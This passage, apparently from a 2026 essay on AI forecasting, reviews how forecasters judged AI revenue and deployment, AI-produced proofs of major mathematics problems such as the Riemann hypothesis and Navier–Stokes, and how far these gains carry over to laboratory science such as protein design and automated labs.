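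Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for all of them, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured answers they already held. One of the three cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for things it leaves out.

Some sceptics have had to revise their views on mathematics. In July 2025, according to Todd, former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted much of the progress that followed, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The remaining dispute is mostly about messier work. Naam grants that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but calls AI's abilities in real research "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to those projected, and urges forecasters to become "AI empiricists". His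 evidence from company research is more relevant than any benchmark to when companies could do without human engineers, but it covers only a few months, which is too short to establish the trend.

### Revenue, drugs and driverless cars

Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' sales. After forecasts for 2025 were too low by a factor of two, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

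For outcomes that depend on roads and clinical trials, there are forecasts but almost no scores. LEAP's median experts gave these figures:

| Outcome in the United States | Baseline | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% in late 2024 | 7.3% | 20% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved drugs | None given | 1.6% | 5% |
| Share of electricity used for AI | About 1% | 4% | 7% |

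The experts' driverless forecast is ambitious, since the share of trips has to triple every year to reach 7.3% by late 2027. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because each new city has its own regulators and a fleet takes time to build. The experts' 7.3% should prove too low if AI forecasters underestimate everything, but Mayland's figure should be closer if they tend to confuse ability with deployment.

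Superforecasters are more optimistic than experts about AI-discovered drugs, the reverse of the usual pattern. They expect these drugs to make up 45% of the relevant sales by 2040, while the experts expect 25%. Forecasters with high estimates cite high success rates in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, and a single very successful drug could dominate the sales figures. Several of those with low estimates reply that early candidates had only ordinary success rates in Phase II, which tests whether a drug benefits patients. They also doubt that AI will shorten the time between Phase I and approval.

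The closest thing to a scored forecast of physical technology comes from the 2022 tournament. The participants who underestimated AI overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. Climate technology is a different industry with different obstacles, so this result is little evidence about robots or medicines. Mayland's calculation is also sensitive to delays. If an accident or a change in the law kept the number of driverless trips flat for a year, his figure for 2030 would fall from 17.3% to about 8.6%, even if the software kept improving.

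## What AI achieved in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Forecasters made some of their largest errors about mathematics. Most of the progress that surprised them came between May and November 2026. At the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who follows AI closely, still put its ability at about the level of contest problems. By late November AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. They had also settled several central questions in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how quickly.

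### The first open problems

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by constructing sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number of about 10⁻³⁸, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *Archive for May, 2026*. Any fixed ε above zero, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture. The model found the construction by itself during a routine evaluation, using advanced results from algebraic number theory. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. The true exponent is still unknown and could be as high as 4/3.

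In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems, which an early version of its Astra model had found using about $2,000 of computing in total. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, including some of the Millennium Prize Problems (Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

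One of the ten results was the existence of non-sofic groups, algebraic structures that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. Two models that were already publicly available, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, then proved the same thing in ordinary chats. Existing models could therefore have solved some of these problems earlier, but nobody had tried them on a capable one. A forecaster who treats every new theorem as a new ability will overestimate the pace of progress, because part of the burst came from a backlog of problems that models could already solve. It is hard to tell how large a part, since knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to find one.

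### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under the standard equations for fluid motion, or whether its speed can grow without limit in finite time.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that other researchers had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

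People contributed much of the groundwork. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that all of the work built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years. He puts the cost of the computing at $15 million or more. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem, and Buckmaster's account of what happened differs from OpenAI's.

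A proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D, would solve the official problem. Under A and B, a flow with no external force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like a tiled pattern. Under C and D, a flow in those same two settings can break down if a smooth external force acts on it. OpenAI proved C and D, as The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains. In its construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inwards while stretching along its axis. The core shrinks and speeds up without limit, but the total energy stays finite.

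The case without a force was still open in mid-September, according to Aaronson. Once the Clay Institute accepts this proof, it can therefore resolve a forecast question about the institute's problem as "yes", but not a question about whether a flow can break down by itself. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a result stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A stronger result could still involve a force, so the exact theorem determines whether it resolves a question about the unforced case.

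### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

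OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that this is, very roughly, 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. In the Navier–Stokes project, the 10,000 agents had written an average of 13 million tokens each. A typical result in October therefore took about as much work as one of those agents had done a month earlier.

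The release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ, in which only the remainder after division by a large prime number counts. It states that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast program can improve on the best known approximations unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

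Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with Khot and other specialists. Earlier attempts had relied on two known codes (ways of writing information with built-in redundancy) and had stalled because of the limitations of both. The model devised a new code, which Moshkovitz calls "Hadamard with a noise test" in a summary that her husband published on his blog (Aaronson 2026). A Lean version accompanies the proof.

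OpenAI's model also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region just below a real part of 1, which narrows towards zero width as the imaginary part grows. The new result means that the count of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by roughly x^(7/8) at most, compared with about x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the proof probably took far more than three hours of computing.

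The model also lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices with a million rows, the exponents alone imply a fifth of the work, but nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

OpenAI had checked some results more thoroughly than others. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is not unusual for mathematics at this level. According to Zvi, none of the three withdrawn results had a Lean proof. Some results also depend on others in the release. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers, so an error in either would invalidate it.

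### What the success rate means

The 372 groups of results are 9.3% of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, but they are not all full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that 63% fully solve the problem and another 27% solve special cases. The rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

| Counted as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
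| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

Even the lowest figure is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. OpenAI's average of three hours covers only successful attempts. If failed attempts took as long, the lowest figure implies that each result took about 11 attempts and 32 hours of computing, and cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

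The model's results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important. That is a success rate of 18% if OpenAI posed all 500, and higher if it posed fewer, compared with 7% or 8% for the rest of the list. Importance isn't the same as difficulty, but forecasters have no reason to assume that AI won't solve a problem just because it is famous.

The rate is much less useful for predicting what the same model could do with more effort, because OpenAI did not describe the roughly 3,600 failures. Suppose the model had ten attempts at each problem. If every attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, the model would solve about 62% of the list. If the remaining problems were beyond it, the figure would stay at 9.3%. To choose between these cases, one would need to know how the failed attempts ended and whether OpenAI had tried any problem more than once.

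AI could solve some problems that were missing from the release. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed a conjecture implying that quantum computers have no very large advantage on most yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson was surprised not to find it among OpenAI's results and assumed that the company had tried it. Within weeks a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, had proved it with an internal Claude model. In late October an OpenAI model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The model found a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slightly slower than exponential growth.

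A forecaster also cannot apply the 9.3% success rate to a different list of problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The rate presumably fell because the problems or the effort per problem had changed. The October list has also lost its easiest problems, so the same model would do worse on those that remain.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. He chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

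His example of Claude's contribution concerns an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, and multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X.

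The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too much for a person to read. A Lean proof can still mislead if its formal statement differs from the original problem, if it relies on extra assumptions or if the checking program has a fault. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library ruled out the first two within a day and ran several independent checkers to guard against the third, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof has since shrunk to about 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

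Three days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs of another major conjecture, Leslie Valiant's 1979 claim that VP and VNP are different, as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reports. The claim means that some polynomials are easy to describe but can't be computed by any short sequence of additions and multiplications. It is the algebraic version of P versus NP, the still-open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to The Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. Since two companies proved the conjecture at nearly the same time, one laboratory's special method can't explain the year's progress.

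### Measuring the pace

Single theorems are a poor measure of the pace of progress because they differ in difficulty and companies choose which ones to attempt and announce. Repeated tests are better. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and each of its problems has a definite answer that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no other AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The revision means the two scores are not strictly comparable, but it could hardly account for a rise this large.

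First Proof, a project founded by 11 mathematicians, tests whether AI can write proofs that experts accept. Each round has ten problems from the contributors' own research whose solutions they had not published, so the answers cannot have been in a model's training data.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI | Organisers tested public models; others sent in answers | Organisers | Organisers; one attempt per problem, no human input |
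| Who judged the proofs | Experts, informally | Anonymous expert referees | About 30 referees, who did not know which system wrote what |
| Correct, best public system | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Correct, OpenAI's model alone | Not comparable | 5 | 7 |
| Cost, best system | Not given | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| Cost, OpenAI's model alone | Not given | $117 | $36 |

In First Proof's February test, the public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought that an internal model had solved five or six, but mathematicians had worked with it, which the rules did not allow. The organisers also found some answers nearly impossible to check and could not easily tell how much people had helped. They therefore ran the June test themselves and turned down offers to include the companies'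 most advanced internal models, Harvard FAS reports. As a result, First Proof's scores lag behind what the best existing systems can do.

In June the best system got six or seven problems "basically right", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The table's June figures of seven and five are worked out from the October results in First Proof (2026), where both systems solved two more problems than in June. The best system, ProofCouncil, is an academic team's software for coordinating several companies' models. Each round has only ten problems, so a gain of two could come from an easier set. It is harder to explain the fall in cost per correct proof that way. Between June and October, it fell from about $23 to $5 for OpenAI's model and from $457 to $210 for ProofCouncil.

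First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the October problems were limited to those with human proofs of at most 12 pages, and that referees graded correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. Wrong answers lost points, so a system scored higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition. Astra had an almost perfect score on FrontierMath, so it is noticeably better at reaching a checkable answer than at writing a proof that specialists find complete and readable.

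Only one system was built on a model that anyone can download, Kimi K3, and it did not solve any problems. Referees considered it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. In research mathematics, then, only a few companies and their customers had the newest abilities.

### Why mathematics suits AI

Reinforcement learning needs verifiable tasks, and proofs are an unusually clear example. A Lean checker accepts any valid proof, however strange its ideas, so developers can reward a model even for an argument that no person has thought of.

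Checking becomes more valuable when attempts are cheap. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 10,000, the chance of at least one correct proof is more than 99.99%. About ten of the 10,000 attempts would produce a correct proof, and the checker would find them. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick out those ten from thousands of others, many of them convincing. That would be hard, judging by the February round of First Proof, in which the models expressed as much confidence in the eight proofs that failed as in the correct ones. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can reduce this problem by trying different approaches.

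Agents can also divide a proof among themselves, because a lemma (an intermediate result) can be treated as finished once the checker accepts it. None of this requires laboratory equipment, patients or months of waiting for a result. Mathematicians had also built up a large stock of precisely stated open problems, so OpenAI could pose 4,000 of them without first defining success. Whether the methods also work in fields that depend on experiments is a separate question.

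### What mathematicians still find missing

The cautious forecasters' objection that AI only recombines known methods was still current after the ten results of August, according to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*. The October result on the zeta function partly fits that description. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that it used many ideas that people "had toyed with" but had not put together, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. On first reading, though, Keating thought the November proof was completely different. Moshkovitz's account of a new code in the Unique Games proof is stronger evidence against the objection than Keating's first impression, because Moshkovitz is a specialist who had studied the argument for weeks.

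There is less evidence that AI can choose good questions. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Zvi quotes, says nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. People chose the 4,000 problems in October, and Alpöge chose both the Riemann hypothesis and the first approach to it. According to Defector, good conjectures are limited, and mathematicians find new ones by struggling with old ones, which teaches them what to ask next. If AI settles the old conjectures without that struggle, good new ones may become scarce. The number of famous problems solved each year would then fall, even if AI kept improving.

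People who expect AI to overcome this limit too point to how quickly it overcame earlier ones. Litt's assessment in January was out of date by May, and he later conceded a bet about what AI could do in mathematics. He thinks models still cannot do certain kinds of high-quality research but expects this to be "a matter of (not too much) time". In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), which Zvi also quotes, Aaronson is impatient with people who find a new reason to dismiss each result. The record is strong evidence against claims that a particular theorem is beyond AI. It is weaker evidence that AI will come up with good conjectures, because a checker can reward a proof within minutes, while mathematicians may need years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

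Many mathematicians also care more about why a statement is true than whether it is. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding, which he says is what matters, and complains that OpenAI's papers are sloppy and badly organised. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and said nobody yet fully understood it. Alpöge does not understand all of it either.

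AI can help with this work too. Moshkovitz used GPT-6 Astra to study the Unique Games proof, and other experts are writing clearer versions. The work is still slow compared with finding the proofs. When Moshkovitz lectured on the proof in early November, four weeks after its release, three hours were not enough to reach the soundness analysis, which shows that a system with no good solution cannot be mistaken for one that has a good solution.

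## How far the gains reach laboratory science

AI improved at mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof within minutes. Cells in a laboratory may take weeks to grow, and trials of a new medicine take years. Forecasters disagree about whether other sciences will soon see advances like the mathematical results of 2026, or whether those results depend on conditions that other sciences lack.

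### Why the gains might carry over

OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck argues in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow. A single wrong step invalidates a proof, so a model that can write long proofs has to reason consistently for hours or days and find its own mistakes. Bubeck expects those skills to be useful in biology and materials science too. He compares the models to students, who learn mathematics because it teaches them to think logically, even if they never write a proof afterwards.

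His colleague Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimisation theory in 12 hours, after making no progress in more than 40 hours of work without AI. Ryu caught the model's errors and steered it in promising directions. A biologist could not correct a model that quickly if each suggestion took a month to test.

Noah Smith, who writes about economics on Noahpinion, argues that science has needed more and more researchers just to keep advancing. The most talented people tend to enter research first, so average ability falls as the number of researchers grows. Smith cites an estimate that the expansion of American research has lowered it by 37% to 53%. If AI agents can do research by themselves, their number depends on the supply of chips and data centres, and training them takes far less time than training a scientist.

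Agents can also read far more than a person can. In one OpenAI project, thousands of agents running on GPT-Rosalind, the company's biology model, studied an atlas of how disrupting individual genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Each agent took one disruption, searched the literature and proposed explanations for its effects. OpenAI's team estimated that people would have needed months to a year for comparable work. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and suggested new leads, which scientists still have to test in the laboratory.

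Smith calls the results so far "very minor, preliminary efforts". He accepts that research may still need people for some essential task, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, but would bet against this lasting much longer.

### Slow feedback and old frameworks

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a News India Times column that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. Cancer research lacks such feedback because it requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Better reasoning may raise the share of experiments that succeed, but it cannot make a patient's body respond sooner. Mukunda also points to the Manhattan Project, which spent only 4% of its budget on the Los Alamos laboratory, where its famous scientists worked, and 80% on plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

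Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, instead separates mathematics from the other sciences. He argues that mathematics suits machines because it consists of formal rules, like chess, while the other sciences study things that nobody could derive from axioms, such as planets, living things and societies.

Weather forecasting fits Mukunda's explanation better than Frank's. The atmosphere is a messy physical system, yet according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, AI can predict temperature, wind and rain 10% to 30% better than conventional methods. Developers can train models on decades of measurements, and forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right. So how quickly a field can check its answers seems to matter more than whether it is formal.

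Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a different objection: AI predicts well within an existing framework, but the largest advances replace the framework. In the nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that most were in low-lying districts. He blamed bad air, but those districts were also closest to the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on his records might have predicted the deaths even better without finding the cause, because the records covered air and elevation but not drinking water.

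Smith would reply that many new ideas combine old ones from different fields, which suits a system trained on all those fields. One of Asimov Press's own examples supports this, since Darwin borrowed from Lyell's geology and from Malthus's work on competition for resources. The new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also suggests that AI can invent concepts.

But a checker could confirm that the code worked. When Einstein proposed special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz's older theory explained the known experiments about equally well, and physicists saw the advantage of Einstein's theory only as they drew further consequences from it. A developer in 1905 would have had no quick way to reward a model for selecting Einstein's theory over Lorentz's. The objection about frameworks is therefore partly that feedback can take years or decades to arrive. Asimov Press doubts that larger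 predictive models will devise new concepts by themselves, so it wants developers to build systems specifically for that purpose.

### The bottleneck formula

Even a perfect theorist would have to wait for experiments. If AI makes a share p of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 40 spent on reading, planning and analysis, and 60 on experiments. If AI does the desk work 100 times as fast, the project takes 60.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.66 times. Even if the desk work took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67 times, so a more intelligent model would hardly help unless it also changed the experiments.

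AI could predict results well enough for scientists to skip experiments that would have failed. Automated laboratories could also take over some of the bench work. Both would increase p, the share of the project that AI affects. The table assumes that good predictions remove half of the experimental work and that robots do a third of the rest, five times as fast as people.

| What AI changes | Share affected (p) | Weeks left of 100 | Speed-up |
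|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work only | 40% | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| Desk work and robots | 60% | 44.4 | 2.25 |
| Desk work and fewer failed experiments | 70% | 30.4 | 3.29 |
| All of these | 80% | 22.4 | 4.46 |

The formula describes how long one project takes, while Smith's argument is mainly about how many projects can run at once. A field with a million AI researchers could investigate many more questions at the same time, even if each took as long as before. Each project would still need equipment, materials and sometimes patients, so laboratory and hospital capacity would soon limit how many could run.

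Drug development is one example. Insilico Medicine's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that getting a drug candidate from discovery to development usually takes about four and a half years (City News Service, *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?*, 2026). With AI and with the research done in China, it can take as little as nine to 12 months. Epoch AI puts trials and approval at another eight years. If those eight years stay the same, the total falls from 12.5 years to about nine, which is 1.4 times as fast.

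Zhavoronkov attributes about two years of the saving to China's research infrastructure and talent. For a company already working there, AI reduces the total from 10.5 years to about nine, making the process less than 1.2 times as fast. The speed-up also depends on which stage is counted as the start. Epoch AI cites a study in which the median time from the first research on a new kind of target to the first clinical trial was 28 years. If AI halved those 28 years but did not shorten the trials, the whole process would be about 1.6 times as fast.

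### Designing proteins that bind

Protein design is the best evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few small proteins that attached to a chosen target, while recent methods need tens or hundreds. Most of that improvement came from specialised models trained on protein databases, but results from 2026 show that general-purpose models can now do some of the work.

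OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design protein shapes using only reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the binding site marked on each, and wrote code that generated matching shapes. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then proposed amino acid sequences to produce those shapes, and other models helped choose which to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

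Eighteen of the successes, more than half, were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though the rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs and define binding. The general model therefore did not clearly outperform the specialised one in the laboratory. The general model's advantage is that a scientist can switch it to a different task by changing the prompt. When OpenAI had it redesign the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound, but starting from a working antibody is much easier than starting from scratch.

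Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in Nature. OpenAI's evidence against this includes two sequences that GPT-6.2 wrote for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. This makes simple copying less likely for these two designs but is weak evidence about the others.

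Anthropic tested a different skill, designing proteins with specialised software. Its models Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview chose where on each target the protein should attach, installed and ran the software, and ranked the results. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to the process but made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound to their target, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's 11%, because Claude used software to create the protein shapes, whereas GPT-6.2 created them itself, and most of the targets were different.

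Claude's rankings show how prediction can replace experiments. In the three main sets of campaigns, Claude produced 41 ranked lists of 30 designs each. Testing only the first design on each list would have taken 41 tests instead of 1,230 and still found a binder for 12 of the 14 targets. But the software's scores did not clearly predict failure. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it, although their typical score was only slightly lower than those for some successful targets.

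These results fit both sides of the argument. General reasoning carried over to a physical science, but in an area with large databases, good simulation tools and a quick test. Binding is only the first of many requirements for a medicine, which must also reach the right tissue, do more good than harm and change the course of a disease.

### Hands and robots

Scientists also need manual skills that few people have written down. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help beginners acquire them. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the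 internet. The main sequence of tasks required participants to grow cells, copy and assemble DNA, and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because only nine people finished the main sequence, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, but it is evidence against a very large one for beginners using those models.

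Better models could fix some of the obstacles. For example, the AI often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest scores so far on three of four tests of biological knowledge, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Other obstacles were practical, and both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch people work, as more helpful than any single model. The result is also weak evidence about experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills and may benefit more from advice.

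Automated laboratories reduce the need for human labour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by robots. Over six months the model designed 36,000 reactions, using the results of earlier ones to plan later ones. The cost of making one protein fell 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026). People still had to step in at times, and the experiment covered only one protein.

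OpenAI argues that much of life science is limited by how quickly researchers can test an idea and try the next one. The argument fits cell-free reactions, which need no living cells and which a machine can run side by side in large numbers. Robots save much less time when the delay comes from the biology itself. A trial that has to follow patients for a year still takes a year, however quickly a machine can prepare the samples.

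### Physics, chemistry and materials

AI has made similar progress in theoretical physics, which is close to mathematics. According to Noahpinion, OpenAI recently produced a proof that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, could be mathematically well-defined, which human theorists had not managed. The proof strengthens the mathematical basis of an existing theory, but it cannot show which particles lie beyond that theory. In a 2024 essay that Mukunda cites, Amodei made the related point that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. In the bottleneck formula, p can be close to 100% for a proof and very small for a question that requires a new accelerator.

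The evidence from chemistry and materials science is weaker. Claude has carried out complex analytical chemistry workflows in minutes, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). This makes it faster to interpret experiments, but not necessarily to run them. In 2025, Epoch AI listed AI-designed materials for capturing carbon among its more speculative examples, because nobody had shown that they worked at scale. A useful material has to be cheap to make and last for years, as well as perform well in a simulation.

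### Predicting which research will succeed

The largest gain in the speed-up table came from avoiding failed experiments, which requires AI to know in advance what will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this with 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned the advances into 17,429 questions and gave them to six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. These are its results for advances that came after its training data ended:

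| Question | GPT-5.4 | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will researchers achieve this result by a certain date? | 49.1% correct | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering "no" |
| Which of four methods will succeed? | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| What method would you propose? | 5.04 out of 10 | None given |
| When will the result appear? | Date score of 0.27 | 0.86 by always giving the average date |

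GPT-5.4 was good at picking a successful method from four options, but it couldn't tell whether a stated result would occur. The methods it proposed itself were often feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to those scientists had used. All six models tended to expect advances later than they came, much as human forecasters have done with AI. The models averaged 63.5% in biology and 48.1% in chemistry at choosing the right method. On the yes-or-no questions, their lowest average was 46.4%, in materials science.

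In a small comparison, people given the same background material as GPT-4o answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for the model. However, GPT-4o was much older than the best models, and all 100 advances in the comparison were about AI. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may still have remembered a result.

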